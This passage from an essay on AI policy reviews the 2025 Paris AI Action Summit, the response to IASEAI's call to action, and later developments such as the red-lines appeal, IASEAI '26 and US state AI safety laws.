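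Many observers did not believe Britain's stated reasons for refusing to sign the summit declaration. Kahn (2025), in *The Paris AI Action Summit was a fork in the road*, thought Britain wanted to avoid antagonising the Trump administration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. But Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, took the refusal as a possible sign that Britain wanted to defend what it had begun at Bletchley. Days later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with either explanation. Britain could easily have had both motives, and it never said what wording it would have accepted.

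Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey signed at Bletchley and are missing from the Paris lists, although their absence does not prove that they refused.

### Vance's speech and the money

The American vice-president, JD Vance, spoke to the leaders on 11 February for about fifteen minutes, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to Kahn's summary, Vance said that American technology would remain the world's "gold standard", that regulation would stay light enough for the industry to grow, and that AI would be free of ideological bias and benefit workers. Vance also attacked the EU's rules on online platforms and data protection. Without naming China, he warned governments against buying cheap technology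 from authoritarian states. CSIS notes that he did not stay to hear the next speaker, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

Vance said that companies asking for AI regulation wanted rules that would lock in their own lead, an argument directly relevant to the call to action. Google's chief executive was sitting behind him, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were in the audience.

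This concern has some merit, because a large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small one. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, accepted it but argued that anyone who takes it seriously should also want vigorous antitrust action against the largest companies. They doubted that the Trump administration wanted such action. Rob Reich of Stanford, in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), thought the success of DeepSeek had refuted the idea that safety advocacy merely protects incumbents. That does not follow, since a cheap new rival gives incumbents more reason to want protection. A better answer is that Russell, Bengio and Stiglitz did not work for AI companies, and that the strictest rules proposed at the OECD would have applied to the most advanced systems, which the largest companies build.

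Most of the money announced in Paris was for building and using AI. Macron announced €109 billion for France, which Ó hÉigeartaigh describes as private investment. Von der Leyen announced €200 billion for Europe. According to CSIS, a group of more than 60 companies and investors pledged €150 billion of that, and the Commission was to add the other €50 billion.

The main public-interest fund was far smaller. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership to promote public interest* (2025) puts its initial funding at $400 million, from the French government, other governments, foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce. Kahn reports a target of $2.5 billion within five years. The French investment pledges alone were about 280 times the initial sum, though the comparison is a little unfair because investors expect a profit. Current AI's money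 was meant for public datasets, open tools and small models.

### The case against the summit and the case for it

Tegmark called the declaration's lack of safety measures "a recipe for disaster", and his institute had urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. Knott heard speakers from the national AI safety institutes describe it at their workshop as "a wasted opportunity". They had wanted more discussion of the International AI Safety Report and for companies to present their safety procedures so that other experts could criticise them.

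The complaint about the companies was the more serious one, because the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul were due by the Paris summit. CSIS found that many of the companies had published their frameworks as promised, but that none presented them at the event and they used the stage to show new products instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and that the summit's organisers had "excised" the discussion of risk.

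In *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem that needs*, McDermid (2025), a safety engineer at the University of York, describes sitting on a panel about trust, governance and industry commitments in the Grand Palais. He admits that the panel reached no firm conclusions, but he valued the contacts he made across four continents and thought the week had strengthened the case for treating AI safety as a shared problem.

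Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors who had been at the OECD the week before, blamed wider complacency. In the University of the Sunshine Coast's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, he argues that governments and the public disregard AI safety because they believe things that are no longer true, such as that AGI is science fiction or that current systems are not smart enough to be hard to control. He also warned fellow supporters of regulation that it is not enough on its own, because accidents come from the way technology, people and organisations interact. Binding standards would need incident reporting, training and research to support them.

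The case for the summit rests mainly on its breadth. Britain had invited about 100 people to Bletchley, while France brought together more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the Paris declaration, compared with CSIS's count of 29 signatories at Bletchley and 11 in Seoul. The gain is smaller than it looks, because China and India had also signed at Bletchley, alongside the United States and Britain, and 27 of the 58 were EU members that had approved the text together. But the summit gave some say to countries that had taken no part in the earlier declarations, including Senegal, Uruguay and Kazakhstan.

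Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the summit's wider agenda, which moved away from existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work, but thought the democracies had missed an opportunity by failing to agree among themselves. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who gave the opening keynote, found the summit energising because so many leaders were trying to understand the technology.

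The weak declaration is partly excusable, because a hundred countries were never likely to agree on binding rules for an industry that two of them dominate. The hosts had less excuse for giving so little of the main programme to a scientific report that governments had commissioned, or to promises that were due that week. Some European officials told CSIS they were so disappointed by the lack of results that they were considering asking for the summits to end.

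### What became of the call

Three web searches found no government, company or summit organiser replying to the call, and no major news outlet reporting on it. The searches did not cover newspaper archives, so they may well have missed a short notice. Officials may also have replied to the association privately.

An Agence France-Presse story from the opening of the summit, carried by The News International (2025), names IASEAI and quotes Russell on weapons that choose their own targets, a military subject that the summit declaration excluded. The story does not mention the call to action.

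Participants' accounts suggest some reasons for the lack of response. The Center for AI Policy supported enforceable rules, but its attendee thought the conference had mostly drawn people who were already convinced. The attendee wanted advocates to spend more time with people who oppose regulation because they worry about competitiveness or national security, or distrust government oversight. Stricter rules for high-risk uses were the attendee's suggestion for a possible compromise. Forrester's complaint about the missing business customers points to another gap, since buyers can write safety conditions into contracts without waiting for legislation.

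Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, was more favourable. In Stanford HAI's collection of comments, she praised the conference as grounded and urgent. She credited it jointly to IASEAI and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. She thought the safety discussions around the summit had moved beyond hypothetical risks to present harms. This contrasts with Forrester's description of existential urgency throughout the event, but the programme had several tracks, so attendees could easily have heard quite different discussions.

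The lack of press coverage is only weak evidence that the call had no influence. Reporters look for conflict and famous names, and Vance provided both. Officials can also use wording from a statement that the press didn't cover.

Signatures on the summit declaration are also a poor measure of how seriously countries take AI safety. Britain refused to sign but funds a government institute that tests advanced models, while Monaco signed without having to spend anything. Better evidence of the call's influence would be a budget or a clause in a bill that followed its wording, or an official who cited it as a reason for acting.

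### From the red-lines appeal to IASEAI '26

In May 2025, after a meeting in Singapore to which OpenAI and Anthropic had sent staff, Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that he felt "much more optimistic" about the next summit, in India. He hoped governments would by then have adopted the kind of safety standards and trials he had called for at the OECD.

Several of the conference's speakers made a more specific demand that September. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable, universal bans on certain uses and behaviours of AI. The organisers cited the international agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Stiglitz and Ressa, along with 70 organisations. Ressa announced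 the appeal at the United Nations.

IASEAI's president, Russell, was connected to the appeal through his research centre at Berkeley, one of its three main organisers. For the launch he repeated, almost word for word, his Paris warning about the last event in human history. The same people were still making the same case, but this is not evidence that any government had accepted it.

Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) compared the long series of such appeals to "experts screaming into the void". Semafor thought the United States and China were unlikely to slow down. No agreement of the kind the signatories wanted had appeared by early December 2026, less than a month before their deadline.

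IASEAI had better access to governments by the India summit in February 2026. It co-hosted a session in New Delhi with AI Safety Connect, the group whose Paris meeting had followed IASEAI '25. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) lists ministers from Singapore and Malaysia on the panel, along with Mathias Cormann of the OECD and a vice-president of the World Bank. Russell told them that building safe systems is a technical problem, but that it is up to governments to make sure nobody builds unsafe ones. He said governments have to work together on this because the harms cross borders.

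The officials mostly agreed that coordination was needed, but they wanted different things from it. Cormann favoured shared reporting of AI incidents, which could eventually lead to an international response centre. Josephine Teo of Singapore, like Russell, compared AI to aviation, but in a more practical way. She said regulators decide how far apart aircraft must be on a runway only after long research and simulation, and AI rules need the same groundwork. Gobind Singh Deo of Malaysia warned that standards are not put into practice unless an agency can enforce them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which helped sponsor the event, wanted the leading laboratories to slow down.

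IASEAI held its second conference in Paris later that month, this time at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body. Russell had said in New Delhi that more than 1,300 people had registered. The only available source for attendance, a short summary on the website The Gentle Light, reports more than 800 people from 65 countries. If that figure and the estimate of 650 for the first conference are about right, attendance grew by roughly a quarter.

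Russell's message had become more pointed. The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* reports that he asked the audience to imagine a world in which people were developing AGI and had set up safety tests, but the systems failed the tests and behaved dangerously. He framed this as hypothetical but clearly meant the present. In 2025 he complained that there were no safety standards, and now he argued that policymakers were ignoring the results of the tests they had.

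The Gentle Light also reports that the United States sent no meaningful delegation. That would fit Vance's speech, but the venue may have mattered as much as the subject, because the country had announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO.

### Laws that match the call

Some of what IASEAI asked for has since happened. The clearest example on global cooperation is a scientific panel that the United Nations convened in 2026, apparently the one the summit declaration had endorsed. The call cannot have been the reason for the panel, because governments had already promised it in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Amandeep Singh Gill, who spoke at IASEAI '25, coordinates the panel's secretariat.

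Binding rules have come mainly from American states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, described both in November 2026. California's law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must report critical incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

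The speakers at the OECD agreed that companies should not judge their own products, and the audits come closest to addressing that concern. None of the three laws requires the pre-release approval that Russell and Tegmark wanted, so a company that publishes its framework and reports its accidents may still release a model that no regulator has examined.

These laws also have origins older than the call. The duty to publish a safety framework makes the voluntary promise made in Seoul legally binding. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, with public support from Russell, Bengio and Hinton, before IASEAI was a legal entity. The governor vetoed that bill and asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. Fei-Fei Li, who gave the summit's opening keynote, was one of the group's leaders, but SB 53 has no known connection to the call.

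The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its code of practice for general-purpose models was also being drafted before the conference. Campos and Touzet found the drafts promising. But in the month of the two Paris meetings, the European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Tasioulas and colleagues note that American businesses had criticised the directive.
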